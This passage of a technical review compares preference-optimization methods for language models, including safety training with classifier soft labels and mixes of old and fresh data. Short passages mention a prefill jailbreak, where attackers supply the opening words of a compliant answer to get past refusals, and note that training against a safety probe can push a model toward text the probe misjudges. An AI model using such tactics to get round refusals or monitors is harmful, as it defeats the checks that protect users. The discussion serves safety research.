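The two terms push $u$ in opposite directions and balance when $\sigma(u)=1-\epsilon$. If $\epsilon$ is 0.1, training stops widening the gap between the two responses once the model gives the chosen one a 90% probability of being preferred, whereas ordinary DPO would keep widening it. A related loss, robust DPO, subtracts the second term and rescales the result. *Alignment with Preference Optimization Is All You Need for LLM Safety* (2024) includes it among the losses it adapts to safety training. If labels are wrong at the rate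 $\epsilon$, the robust loss equals, on average, the ordinary loss on clean labels, while the conservative loss is biased towards less confident preferences.

Deng and colleagues give each pair its own soft label. The classifiers' confidence in the recorded order is

$$\gamma = \frac{e^{\alpha R_w}}{e^{\alpha R_w}+e^{\alpha R_l}} = \sigma\big(\alpha(R_w-R_l)\big)$$

where $R_w$ and $R_l$ are the scores of the chosen and rejected responses. The constant $\alpha$ is 7.5, and $\beta$ is 1.5.

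Suppose a model gives two answers to a request for a fake ID, a warning and a list of documents to forge, and the classifiers score them at 0.5 and 0.3. Multiplying the gap of 0.2 by 7.5 gives 1.5, so $\gamma$ is 0.82. Training raises $u$ from zero to 1.5, where the model's preference reaches 0.82 and the loss reaches its minimum of 0.48. Since $\beta$ is also 1.5, the gap between $h_w$ and $h_l$ is then 1, so the warning is about 2.7 times as likely relative to the list as it was before training. Ordinary DPO would have a loss of 0.20 at $u=1.5$ and would keep raising $u$ to lower it.

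This example uses $1-\epsilon=\gamma$, as the paper's convergence analysis does. The method description instead sets $\epsilon=\gamma$, which would reverse the training. In the example, the model would learn to prefer the list of documents with a probability of 82%, and the more certain the classifiers were, the more strongly training would push the model towards the unsafe answer. This setting would also break the paper's own condition that $\epsilon$ must be below 0.5. The method description probably contains a slip, and the experiments probably used $1-\epsilon=\gamma$, because the reported training curves show the model's preferences moving towards those of the classifiers and the trained models became safer. This is an inference from the results, so anyone who wants to use the method should confirm it in the code.

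The sensible version of the method softens labels much more often than it reverses them. The chosen response in each pair starts with the higher classifier score, so $\gamma$ starts above 0.5, and the preference can flip only if the classifiers later score the other response higher.

### Does training only change the ranking?

Under the DPO formula, the ideal policy and the reference model can produce the same set of responses, but not necessarily at similar rates. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a one-point advantage in reward multiplies a response's odds relative to another by about 22,000. A response that the reference model would give once in a million attempts can then become common, even though no sample of practical size from that model would have contained it. This is re-ranking only if the list being ranked includes every possible response.

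Deng and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1.5 in their experiments. At that value, the same gap multiplies the odds by only 1.9, and the hypothesis looks much more reasonable. However, they multiply the classifier scores by $\alpha$ before using them in training. A one-point gap between two scores then moves the target for $u$ to 7.5 and changes the odds by a factor of $e^{7.5/1.5}$, or about 150, as an unscaled one-point gap would if $\beta$ were 0.2. Deng and colleagues trained the classifiers to separate safe from unsafe responses by a margin of one point, so gaps of this size are probably common.

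The paper gives indirect evidence for the hypothesis. It sorts unsafe responses into eleven hazard categories and shows that the mix of categories is similar whether the classifiers or a full reward model choose the responses, which indicates that the two ways of ranking agree with each other. A direct test would compare responses before and after training, and a table in the appendix allows a rough comparison. Before training, 33.4% of sampled responses were unsafe, and 11.9% of those violated privacy. After one epoch, 20.2% were unsafe, and 23.6% of those violated privacy. Privacy violations therefore rose from 4.0% to 4.8% of all responses, while the overall unsafe rate fell by two fifths. The second sample seems to have been much smaller, so the rise may be due to chance, but the mix of harmful content did not stay fixed.

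There is also reason to doubt the other half of the hypothesis, that training changes rankings a lot. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) trained GPT-2, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-2-7B with DPO on HH-RLHF and compared the probabilities each model gave the two responses in a pair. DPO corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs before the model began to overfit. It mostly widened the gap in pairs already in the right order. This does not directly refute Deng and colleagues' claim, which concerns the model's own most likely responses, because the HH-RLHF responses came from another model. But it suggests that a correct new label often fails to change the model's ranking.

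In their most informative test, Deng and colleagues started from a model they had deliberately trained to be toxic. Their method lowered its unsafe rate only from 48.2% to 44.1%, compared with a drop from 28.0% to 21.4% when they started from a model fine-tuned on safe answers. They explain that nearly all of the toxic model's likely responses scored badly, which left little to learn from ranking them. This matches the coverage argument that re-ranking can promote a good response only if the starting model writes one. To remedy this, they fine-tune the model on safe examples first, which in effect supplies the missing responses from another source.

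### Results on harmful prompts

The main comparison used Llama-2 and Qwen2.5 base models without prior safety training. Llama Guard 2 and MD-Judge, two automatic safety judges that often disagreed, rated answers to three sets of harmful prompts. The table gives the average unsafe rate over the six combinations of prompt set and judge. Ordinary DPO used the existing pairs, while online DPO sampled new responses every epoch and labelled them with a separate seven-billion-parameter reward model.

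| Starting model | DPO | Re-ranking | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 25.7% | 21.4% | 17.1% |
| Llama-2-13B | 25.7% | 24.6% | 22.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 10.8% | 5.9% as printed, 7.2% recalculated | 4.8% |

On Llama-2-7B, re-ranking achieved half of online DPO's improvement over ordinary DPO. On the 13-billion-parameter model it achieved about a third, and this result is weaker than it looks because plain fine-tuning already reached 25.0%. On Anthropic's red-team prompts, both judges rated the larger model less safe after re-ranking than after ordinary DPO.

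The Qwen result is uncertain because the paper's figures are inconsistent. The six rates for re-ranking average 7.2%, but the paper reports an average of 5.9%. The two rates for the Salad-Bench test are identical to those for ordinary DPO. If someone copied them by mistake, the reported average could be correct. Depending on which average is right, re-ranking achieved between 60% and 80% of online DPO's improvement.

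The gains also came with a lower score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. A safe rating doesn't always mean a good answer. When asked how to get a fake ID, Llama-2-7B trained on the re-ranked pairs replied that there is no such thing as a fake identification card, and both judges rated this reply safe.

Much of the improvement comes from the new responses. When Deng and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B with ordinary DPO on pairs that they had sampled from the model and ranked with the classifiers, the unsafe rate was 22.8%. The new pairs therefore account for 2.9 of the 4.3 points between ordinary DPO on the old pairs and the full method, and the soft labels account for the other 1.4. With IPO, the loss that Tang and colleagues used, the new pairs lowered the unsafe rate even more, from 28.6% to 22.8%, without soft labels. The main results do not include the experiment most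 relevant to a developer who wants to avoid sampling, which would apply the classifiers' soft labels to the old pairs.

### Do the classifiers work on the model's own answers?

The classifiers learn from text written by Alpaca models but then have to judge text from Llama-2 or Qwen2.5. The same distribution shift that affects old datasets could therefore make the labels less reliable. In a study of online DPO, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) notes more generally that a labelling model's agreement with a fixed dataset does not establish that it will be reliable on responses a policy writes later.

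The best evidence comes from a simpler use of the classifiers. Deng and colleagues left the model unchanged, sampled several answers to each prompt, and returned the one with the highest classifier score. This should make the answers much safer if the classifiers work on the model's own text. The unsafe rate fell from 41.1% to 25.1% for Llama-2-7B, about as low as with DPO, and from 26.1% to 14.4% for Qwen2.5-7B, but only from 38.4% to 36.3% for Llama-2-13B.

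The failure on the 13-billion-parameter model is surprising, because its hidden states had separated safe from unsafe text in the dataset even more clearly than the smaller model's. Clear separation on other models' text evidently did not guarantee good choices among the model's own answers. The full method also did worst on this model, as one would expect if weak classifiers produce weak labels. Deng and colleagues suggest that model size is not directly related to toxicity, but that would not explain why choosing among several answers helped so little. They also observed that unsafe answers from the untrained models tended to be longer and more complex than safe ones. A classifier could score well on the dataset by picking up on length, and would then do badly wherever length does not predict safety.

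A full reward model chose safe responses more often than the classifiers did, both before and after training. The untrained model gave eight responses per prompt, of which a third were unsafe on average. The classifiers' first choice among them was unsafe 20.8% of the time, and the reward model's 16.2%. After an epoch of training, these rates fell to 12.0% for the classifiers and 7.0% for the reward model. The classifiers achieved about 70% of the reward model's reduction in unsafe responses before training, and about 60% after.

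Results for similar classifiers, usually called probes, are mixed. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* reports that linear probes for deception may fail on new kinds of data. When restricted to a few of the main directions in which the hidden states vary, probes for Llama-3.1-8B did nearly as well on three unfamiliar datasets as probes trained on those datasets. A contributed talk at the Actionable Interpretability workshop reported more encouraging results. Probes trained on synthetic examples to detect conversations with a risk of serious harm performed well on varied real-world data. *Advancing LLM Safe Alignment with Safety Representation Ranking* also uses hidden states to choose the safest of several candidate answers, and reports much better resistance to adversarial prompts.

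Safety may be an easier target for such probes than preference in general. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) found that a linear probe could pick the preferred reply in HH-RLHF only about 61% of the time. Anthropic's workers and researchers agreed with each other at a similar rate, so much of the difficulty probably comes from the labels. However, none of this work uses the probe as the training signal. Training against a probe can push a model toward text that the probe misjudges, so a probe that works well as a monitor may work less well as a reward.

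### The claimed 300-fold saving

Deng and colleagues measure training compute in arithmetic operations. Ordinary DPO needs 2.0 times as many operations as plain fine-tuning, their method 2.1 times, and online DPO 688 times. Online DPO therefore needs about 330 times as many as their method, which the paper rounds to 300.

The figure depends on counting the same work, generating responses, in two different ways. For online DPO, the appendix counts each generated response as 256 forward passes, although its formula gives 240 for the prompt and response lengths it states. Online DPO generates eight responses per prompt in every epoch, which comes to 2,048 passes. If a backward pass takes twice as much compute as a forward pass, an epoch of fine-tuning takes the equivalent of three forward passes per prompt, so this sampling alone accounts for a factor of 683. The paper's own method also samples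 several responses per prompt before training, but the appendix appears to count all of that sampling as a single forward pass.

If we count sampling the same way for both methods, and assume that re-ranking also draws eight responses per prompt, its sampling takes the same 2,048 passes per prompt. Re-ranking samples once, while online DPO samples again in every epoch. Over three epochs, online DPO takes about 6,200 passes per prompt in total and re-ranking about 2,070, a threefold saving. Over five epochs, the saving is fivefold. If re-ranking drew only two responses per prompt, the saving over three epochs would be about twelvefold.

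The estimate of 256 passes is too high for ordinary practice because its formula assumes that the model processes the whole text again for each new token. Standard software stores and reuses the earlier results, so generating a response takes about as much arithmetic as a single pass, and online DPO takes roughly eight times as much computation as fine-tuning. Over three epochs, re-ranking would reduce computation by a factor of between two and three. The saving in hours would be somewhat larger, since generation takes longer than its amount of arithmetic alone would imply. But as long as both methods draw the same number of responses per round, sampling once can't save much more than a factor equal to the number of rounds.

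## The case for mixing old and fresh data

A developer can combine old pairs with fresh ones. Some researchers argue that training depends not only on where responses come from but also on how good they are, how much they vary, and how clearly the chosen response in a pair differs from the rejected one. A model's own responses resemble what it will write later, but they are only as good as the model, and two samples from it may be nearly the same. Responses from other models can be better or more varied. If so, the best dataset combines sources, and the developer has to decide how much of each to use and when.

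### When fresh data does worse

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, trained several models with DPO for two rounds and tried every order of old and fresh data. The old pairs came from UltraFeedback, the chat dataset that Zhou and colleagues used for WPO. For the fresh pairs, the current model wrote two responses to each UltraFeedback prompt. A small preference model, PairRM, labelled both the old and fresh pairs. The table shows length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 win rates.

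| Round 1, round 2 | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr-7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Old | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Old, old | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Old, fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh, old | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh, fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

In the first round, Llama, which Meta had already trained on preferences, gained three times as much from fresh data as from old data. Zephyr, a version of Mistral-7B with only supervised fine-tuning, gained less than half as much from fresh data as from old data. After one round on old data, however, Zephyr benefited far more from fresh data, and it finished 14 points higher than it did after two fresh rounds. Phi-2 (a smaller model from Microsoft), Qwen2.5-1.5B and Pythia-6.9B all did slightly better with old data throughout, but their scores stayed below 10%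 and often changed by only a point or two, and the paper gives no error bars.

Sun and colleagues explain the pattern by dividing training into two stages. In the first, preference injection, the model rarely writes responses that the judge rates highly, so it learns more from varied responses by other models. In the second, preference fine-tuning, the model already writes reasonable responses and gains most from high-quality ones.

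To separate these properties from the source of the data, they trained Zephyr on a third set of pairs, written by Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Like UltraFeedback's responses, these were off-policy for Zephyr, but they were better. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, a random Llama response beat UltraFeedback's chosen response 59% of the time. The Llama responses were less diverse by a measure that compares the log-probabilities of the two responses in a pair, though this reflects contrast within a pair more than variety across the dataset.

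In the first round, Zephyr gained 12.7 points from UltraFeedback, 5.4 from Llama's pairs and 5.6 from its own. In a second round, after a first on UltraFeedback, it gained 3.0, 8.6 and 12.5 from the same three sources. Whether the pairs came from Llama or Zephyr made little difference in the first round but seemed to matter in the second. Zephyr still scored slightly below Llama on AlpacaEval by then, so its responses were probably no better than Llama's, yet they added about four points more.

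### A test for the two stages

Sun and colleagues propose a test that a developer can run before each round:

1. Take about 2,000 prompts that each have two old responses, and have the current model write two new ones.
2. Have the preference model compare each new response with each old one, which makes four comparisons per prompt.
3. If the old responses win more often, the model is in the first stage and should train on the old pairs. Otherwise it should train on fresh ones.

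The test costs about 3% as much as one pass of DPO over the full dataset. Its justification starts from an ideal distribution $\pi_G$, defined by the judge's preferences:

$$p^*(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(\log \pi_G(y_1\mid x) - \log \pi_G(y_2\mid x)\big)$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, this makes $\pi_G$ proportional to $e^{r}$. The better dataset is the one whose source is closer to $\pi_G$. Nobody can compute that distance, so Sun and colleagues check how often each source ranks two responses in the same order as the judge. They assume that each source gives its own responses a higher probability than the other's. A source's ranking then matches the judge's exactly when the judge prefers that source's response, so they only need to count how often the judge prefers each source's responses.

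Llama's fresh responses won 62–69% of comparisons with the old responses, and Phi-2's won 23–25%. Zephyr's won 40% at first and 66% after a round of training on old data. The paper's formula defines this score as the share won by the old responses, but its results fit only if the score is the share won by the fresh ones. In each case, the data favored by this test led to the larger gain.

The recommendation was wrong for Zephyr after a round of training on fresh data. The new responses won 58% of the comparisons, but training on the old pairs gave a gain of 8.5 points, compared with 5.5 for the new ones. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the quality of the new responses, which won only 46% of the time when GPT-4 Turbo compared them with UltraFeedback's chosen responses. The recommendation can therefore depend on the judge and on which responses it compares.

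The test also measures only quality, although diversity is supposed to matter most in the first stage. A model that gave the same excellent answer every time would win every comparison, but DPO would learn nothing from its pairs. Following the recommended order can also hurt performance with some losses. When the researchers replaced DPO with SLiC-HF, an older method, Llama reached 28.9% after a round on old data. They then switched to fresh data, as the test indicated, and Llama fell to 12.7% after the next round.

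### Quality and contrast

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, compared data sources across a wider range of conditions. Their own method, QRPO, doesn't need pairs at all. It replaces a response's reward with its quantile, the share of the reference model's responses that score no higher. For the reference model's own responses, these quantiles are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The constant $Z(x)$, which DPO has to cancel because nobody can compute it, then has a simple value:

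$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\,(e^{1/\beta}-1)$$

For a fair comparison, the QRPO paper tests QRPO, DPO and two other methods, each in six data settings. The model either did or did not first fine-tune on the dataset's chosen responses. It then trained on the original pairs or on fresh pairs drawn from six responses it had written to each prompt before preference training began. A reward model called ArmoRM scored the six responses, and the fresh pairs were either the best and worst of them or two picked at random. The paper calls these fresh responses off-policy because they don't change as training proceeds.

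The table shows average ArmoRM scores for DPO on validation prompts, multiplied by 1,000. The responses in the Magpie-Air dataset came from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was stronger than both models in the experiment. The responses in UltraFeedback were generally worse than what these two models could write.

| First fine-tuned on chosen responses? | Preference pairs | Llama, Magpie-Air | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
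|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | None | 149.3 | 157.4 | 127.8 | 133.5 |
| No | Old | 187.1 | 176.4 | 144.5 | 136.8 |
| No | Fresh, best and worst | 173.4 | 180.3 | 148.0 | 147.5 |
| No | Fresh, random | 177.4 | 179.1 | 147.0 | 144.1 |
| Yes | Old | 191.2 | 187.2 | 143.9 | 140.2 |
| Yes | Fresh, best and worst | 187.4 | 186.9 | 144.2 | 146.9 |
| Yes | Fresh, random | 187.2 | 185.9 | 143.0 | 144.1 |

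On Magpie-Air, both models scored highest with the old pairs after fine-tuning on the chosen responses, although the old pairs' lead was tiny for Mistral. On UltraFeedback, fresh pairs did best. Together, these results support the view that using a model that writes better responses can make up for distribution shift. But the UltraFeedback comparison is biased towards fresh data, because ArmoRM both labelled the fresh pairs and scored the trained models, while GPT-4 had labelled the old pairs.

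A larger reward gap doesn't always make a preference pair more useful, because the gap can come from an unusual response that the reward model overrates. If rewards are roughly normally distributed, the gap between the best and worst of six responses is more than twice the gap between two random ones. But Matrenok and colleagues found that DPO sometimes did better with random pairs, most clearly for Llama on Magpie-Air without the extra fine-tuning. When they corrected the scores for length, random pairs did better in all four Magpie-Air comparisons and worse in all four on UltraFeedback, by one to three points each time.

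The strength of the KL penalty also affected which source of responses worked best. When Llama trained with QRPO on Magpie-Air, its own responses gave better results than the stronger model's at $\beta = 0.1$, but the stronger model's responses gave the best results of all at $\beta = 0.003$. A weak penalty lets the policy move a long way towards the stronger model, but Matrenok and colleagues doubt that this would be stable in a large pipeline that has to teach many skills.

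### InCo-DPO: another model starts the response

Instead of mixing pairs from different sources, a developer can mix sources within a single response. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *InCo-DPO*, have a stronger model write the first few words and the policy write the rest:

1. For each prompt, a strong outside model, usually Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, writes the first two, four or eight tokens.
2. The policy continues from there to the end of the response, at a temperature of 0.6 instead of the usual 0.8.
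3. After five such responses, a reward model scores them all. The best becomes the chosen response and the worst the rejected one.
4. The policy trains on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

The method relies on a tendency for responses that begin well to be good overall. Wang and colleagues scored the first 100 tokens of Llama's responses and then the full responses, and found a correlation of 0.81 between the two scores. Some responses were shorter than 100 tokens, which inflates that figure.

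The InCo-DPO paper measured distribution shift with WPO's weight, which is close to 1 for text the model would write itself. For Gemma-2-9B, an open Google model, fresh responses had a weight of 0.91, while Qwen's responses had a weight of 0.54 and a higher average reward. InCo-DPO's responses, which start with a short prefix, had a weight of 0.90 and nearly the same reward as Qwen's, so the prefix gave most of the improvement in quality with very little distribution shift. Longer prefixes raised the reward further, up to about 50 tokens, but the trained model did best with prefixes of 2 to 10 tokens.

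| Training data | Gemma-2-9B, AlpacaEval 2 | Gemma-2-9B, Arena-Hard | Llama-3-8B, AlpacaEval 2 | Llama-3-8B, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's responses | 65.8% | 54.6% | 46.9% | 35.1% |
| The model's own responses | 68.4% | 56.8% | 48.1% | 35.2% |
| InCo-DPO | 71.9% | 60.8% | 50.6% | 37.9% |

Arena-Hard is a set of 500 difficult prompts. Prompts from other datasets gave larger gains on AlpacaEval, at 5.0 points for Infinity-Preference and 7.3 for HelpSteer2.

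Part of the gain may come from other differences between the runs. At the usual temperature of 0.8, InCo-DPO scored 70.6% with Gemma, so the lower temperature accounts for 1.3 of its 3.5-point advantage. Wang and colleagues also searched for the best learning rate and prefix length for InCo-DPO, but used recommended settings when training on ordinary fresh data. Matrenok and colleagues warn about such unequal tuning, which tends to favour the new method.

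InCo-DPO still has to generate and score full responses from the policy, and it also needs access to a large model. The large model generates very little text, so most of its compute goes to processing the prompts. The better starts may also reduce sampling, since two InCo-DPO responses per prompt worked about as well as five ordinary ones.

Wang and colleagues also had the policy rewrite Qwen's full responses in its own words. This raised the reward slightly more, but the weight fell to 0.68 and DPO did no better than with fresh data. With WPO instead of DPO, rewriting reached 75.7% on AlpacaEval, the highest score in the paper, although continuation was still better on Arena-Hard. Reweighting and mixing can therefore complement each other, but WPO was unreliable. On Llama, it did worse than DPO whether the mixture was of whole responses or of prefixes and continuations.

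### MetaAPO: learning when to sample

Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling*, try to draw new responses only where the old pair is least useful. Their method, MetaAPO, first trains the model on the old pairs with DPO. It then works through the dataset in three rounds:

1. Compute the DPO loss of each old pair under the current policy. A small network turns this number into a weight $w$ between 0 and 1.
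2. With probability $1-w$, sample eight new responses to the prompt. A reward model scores them, and the best and worst form a new pair. If there is no sampling for a prompt, drop its old pair from the round too.
3. Train the policy on the remaining prompts with the combined loss $w\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{old}} + (1-w)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{new}}$.
4. Every eight training steps, update the small network. If the policy has a lower loss on the new pairs than on the old ones, lower $w$ for pairs of that kind. Otherwise raise it.

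If an old pair's $w$ is 0.3, MetaAPO has a 70% chance of sampling for that prompt, and the new pair then counts for 70% of the prompt's loss. If $w$ is 0.9, the chance is only 10%, and the old pair counts for 90% of the loss. Most pairs with a high weight therefore drop out, so an old pair's average influence is $w(1-w)$, which is at most 0.25. A new pair's is $(1-w)^2$. In the main experiment, MetaAPO sampled for 58% of prompts, which implies that new pairs carried at least 58% of the total weight if $w$ changed little between sampling and training. So MetaAPO uses both old and fresh data, but learns mostly from fresh data after its initial training.

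The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-4o as the judge. Yang and colleagues trained the reward model on UltraFeedback as well, so the fresh pairs did not add preferences from another dataset.

| Method | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Prompts with new responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO on old pairs | 25.2% | 28.9% | None |
| Online DPO | 40.0% | 38.0% | 100% |
| PPO | 40.5% | 40.8% | 100% |
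| MetaAPO | 43.2% | 43.9% | 58% |
| MetaAPO, new responses for every prompt | 42.0% | 40.2% | 100% |
| MetaAPO, fixed threshold for sampling | 42.9% | 40.7% | 53% |
| MetaAPO, random half of prompts | 38.5% | 37.3% | 50% |
| MetaAPO, equal weights in the loss | 37.7% | 39.2% | 67% |

Sampling fresh responses for selected prompts did better than sampling them for every prompt. But a fixed threshold on the loss did almost as well as the learned network on AlpacaEval, so a developer could get much of the benefit with this simpler rule. Weighting the two losses equally hurt performance more than any change to the sampling, except on Arena-Hard, where sampling for a random half of the prompts was worse.

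Yang and colleagues describe the network as predicting how much a new sample would help, but it actually compares how well the policy already agrees with the two sets of labels. A new pair can have a low loss because the policy has nothing left to learn from it, and the update rule still shifts weight towards such pairs. The method works well in these tests, but the explanation for its success is incomplete.

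Another MetaAPO experiment restored all the old pairs that the method normally drops. The raw AlpacaEval win rate barely changed, but the length-corrected rate fell from 50.4% to 38.4%, which suggests that the model began to write longer answers. More old data did not help once the model had already trained on it.

The whole MetaAPO procedure took 186 minutes on eight processors, compared with 395 for online DPO and 936 for PPO. Sampling time fell by more than two thirds, although MetaAPO skipped only 42% of the prompts. It still needs a reward model and eight responses for each prompt it selects.

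### HyPO: old labels and unlabelled fresh samples

The cheapest of these methods needs no new labels. Song and colleagues designed HyPO after proving that DPO can drift away from the reference model without its loss showing any sign of it. It keeps the DPO loss on old pairs and adds a real KL penalty:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

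Each training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of old pairs and compute the DPO loss.
2. Sample responses from the current policy to prompts from the dataset.
3. For each new response, compute $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ from the two models' probabilities.
4. Update the policy to lower the DPO loss, and at the same time make each new response less likely in proportion to its log-ratio.

Applying the penalty doesn't require anyone to judge whether a response is good. If the policy has become 20 times as likely as the reference model to give some response, the response's log-ratio is about 3, and the penalty pushes its probability down with a strength of $3\lambda$. If the log-ratio is negative, the penalty pushes the probability up.

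On summaries, HyPO had a win rate of 46.4% to DPO's 42.2% with a 1.4-billion-parameter model, and 50.5% to 44.4% with a 2.8-billion-parameter model. Its KL divergence was also lower, at 27 compared with 45 for the smaller model and 49 compared with 69 for the larger. When training continued for five passes over the data, HyPO drifted much less than DPO. On general chat with Llama-3-8B, HyPO raised the AlpacaEval win rate from 28.4% to 30.7%. DPO lowered the model's score on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, from 8.10 to 7.75, and HyPO avoided this drop.

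HyPO scored lower than PPO on summaries, but it needs neither a reward model nor PPO's value function. Its main drawback is that it must generate text at every step. The penalty also applies equally to all changes from the reference model, so it would discourage useful ones, such as removing a harmful behavior.

Song and colleagues also give a reason to keep the old pairs: a model can learn from them about responses they don't contain. Suppose two features describe three responses, with values (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1), and the model starts by giving each response a third of the probability. The dataset contains only the first two, and labellers prefer the second. To fit that label, the model puts more weight on the second feature. If the weights move from (1, 1) to (0, 2), the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%. Both responses in the dataset have become less likely, and the unseen third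 has become more likely. This is an improvement if the third response is better in the same way as the second. If it shares the feature but is harmful, training on the old pair has made a harmful response more likely, and only a labelled sample from the new policy would reveal that.

### How old fresh samples can be

In most of these experiments, the fresh data were somewhat old by the time the model trained on them. Sun and colleagues sampled once per round and then trained for about 480 updates. In MetaAPO, the last samples in each round were probably about 100 updates old. These delays are much longer than the ten updates that did little harm in Lanchantin and colleagues' chat experiments. Sun and colleagues' results may therefore understate how much fresh data can help, although the long rounds would not explain why Phi-2 got worse.

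Developers of large open models also work in rounds. According to Matrenok and colleagues, Meta trained Llama 3 with several rounds of DPO at a $\beta$ of 0.1, each time using the latest model as the reference and sampling from it. Sun and colleagues report that the Qwen3 team trained models for reasoning using other models' responses first and then the models' own, which is the order that worked best for Zephyr. The Qwen3 team used supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs.

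### Do the gains apply to safety?

However, nearly all of these gains are in general chat, and most come from UltraFeedback, which has no safety component. The MetaAPO paper gives one example of a safe reply, in which the model declines to explain tax fraud to a user who has set up a fictional world without refusals, but one example can't establish an attack success rate.

Supporters could reply that these methods aren't specific to chat. Sun and colleagues define their stages relative to a judge and an old dataset, so a developer could run the same test with a safety classifier as the judge. A model might be in the second stage for helpfulness but the first for safety. Yang and colleagues also describe a version of MetaAPO with a separate weight for each objective, including harmlessness, though none of their benchmarks measures safety.

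Win rates mostly reflect a model's common responses, but safety often depends on rare ones. A type of harmful answer that appears once in 10,000 responses would probably not appear in a test with 2,000 prompts and two new responses to each, so the model could win almost every comparison and still have the problem.

A more specific risk is that InCo-DPO could produce harmful answers to dangerous prompts that the policy would not have given by itself. In one of the paper's examples, a prompt asks for a particular event and the policy declines to give one. When another model supplies the opening "A few years ago", the policy continues with a detailed account, and the reward model scores this higher. That request was harmless, but attackers get around refusals in the same way, by supplying the first words of a compliant answer. Such harmful answers would be useful if the labels reliably marked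 them as worse, but dangerous if a reward model trained for helpfulness scored them higher.

One reason for mixing is specific to safety. If a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of dangerous requests, only about 4% of its fresh pairs will contain one safe and one harmful response. In the rest, both responses get the same safety label, so they can't be ranked by safety. Old datasets contain many harmful answers, so they could supply more pairs with one of each. But if one model wrote the safe answers and another the harmful ones, the policy may learn to recognise which model wrote an answer instead of whether it is harmful. *More is Less* also found that mixing sources within safety data can make a model easier to attack.

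## Does online sampling help through new responses or through a separate reward model?

In iterative DPO, a reward model usually labels the new responses. In the strictest comparisons, researchers train that reward model on the same old pairs that ordinary DPO uses, so its labels add no new human judgement. Iterative DPO still outperforms ordinary DPO, which is puzzling.

The data-processing inequality implies that nothing computed from a dataset can hold more information about human preferences than the dataset itself. A reward model trained on old pairs therefore adds no information about those preferences, and sampling from the policy adds only random text. This leaves the puzzle of why online sampling would help when such a model labels the new responses. Kim and colleagues' proof that fresh sampling reduces the number of labels needed does not resolve the puzzle, because it assumes an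 exact labeller who supplies new information about every pair.

*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that under ideal conditions DPO and RLHF give the same policy, however few preference pairs there are. The conditions are that every available reward model corresponds to an available policy and vice versa, and that training finds the exact optimum.

In their experiments, the two methods produced different policies, even though they used the same starting model, optimiser, settings and number of steps for both. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts. In the online runs, the policy wrote 25 summaries per post, and a reward model trained on the existing preference pairs picked the best and worst. Online DPO won by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the gap stayed about the same when they used only a fraction of the dataset.

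The inequality limits how much a perfect learner could extract from the old pairs, but real training extracts less. Iterative DPO might extract more because the policy trains on its own new responses, or because a separate reward model learns more from the pairs than the policy does. If the reward model explains the gain, a developer could train one on old safety data and skip most of the sampling.

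### Explicit and implicit rewards

A policy trained with DPO is also a reward model. Its implicit reward for a response is $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so a response scores highly if training has made it more likely. An explicit reward model starts from the same network but replaces the layer that predicts words with one that outputs a single score. Both can train on the same preference pairs with the same Bradley-Terry loss.

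*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compared the implicit reward with a separate reward model, using three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. The two were about equally accurate on held-out pairs from the training dataset, but on other datasets the implicit reward was less accurate, by 3 percentage points on average and by up to 7.

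Lin and colleagues then used each kind of reward to label new responses in iterative DPO. After ordinary DPO, Gemma-2B, a small Google model, had a length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of 10.1%. Two rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 11.1% with implicit rewards and 13.9% with explicit rewards, so most of the benefit of iteration depended on the separate reward model.

The explicit models also did better on the safety part of RewardBench, a set of test pairs for reward models. When trained on HH-RLHF, the explicit version of Gemma-2B ranked 74% of the pairs correctly and the implicit version 68%. But the training data mattered far more. When trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare chatbots, the two versions scored 38% and 33%, both worse than guessing.

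### A test with a known reward

In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) ran the most direct test of the two explanations. They fine-tuned a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF as a "golden" reward model, whose scores they treated as the truth. They used it to relabel the pairs, with some randomness as the Bradley-Terry model requires, and later to evaluate the trained policies. The policies were Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, trained on about 4,700 single-turn prompts.

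The explicit model's preference probabilities were closer to the golden ones than the implicit model's, and it was better at finding the best and worst of 2 to 16 new responses. Some of this advantage could come from more effective training. The main text describes the same learning rate and batch size throughout, but the appendix lists a learning rate for the explicit model ten times that of the policies, and twice the batch size.

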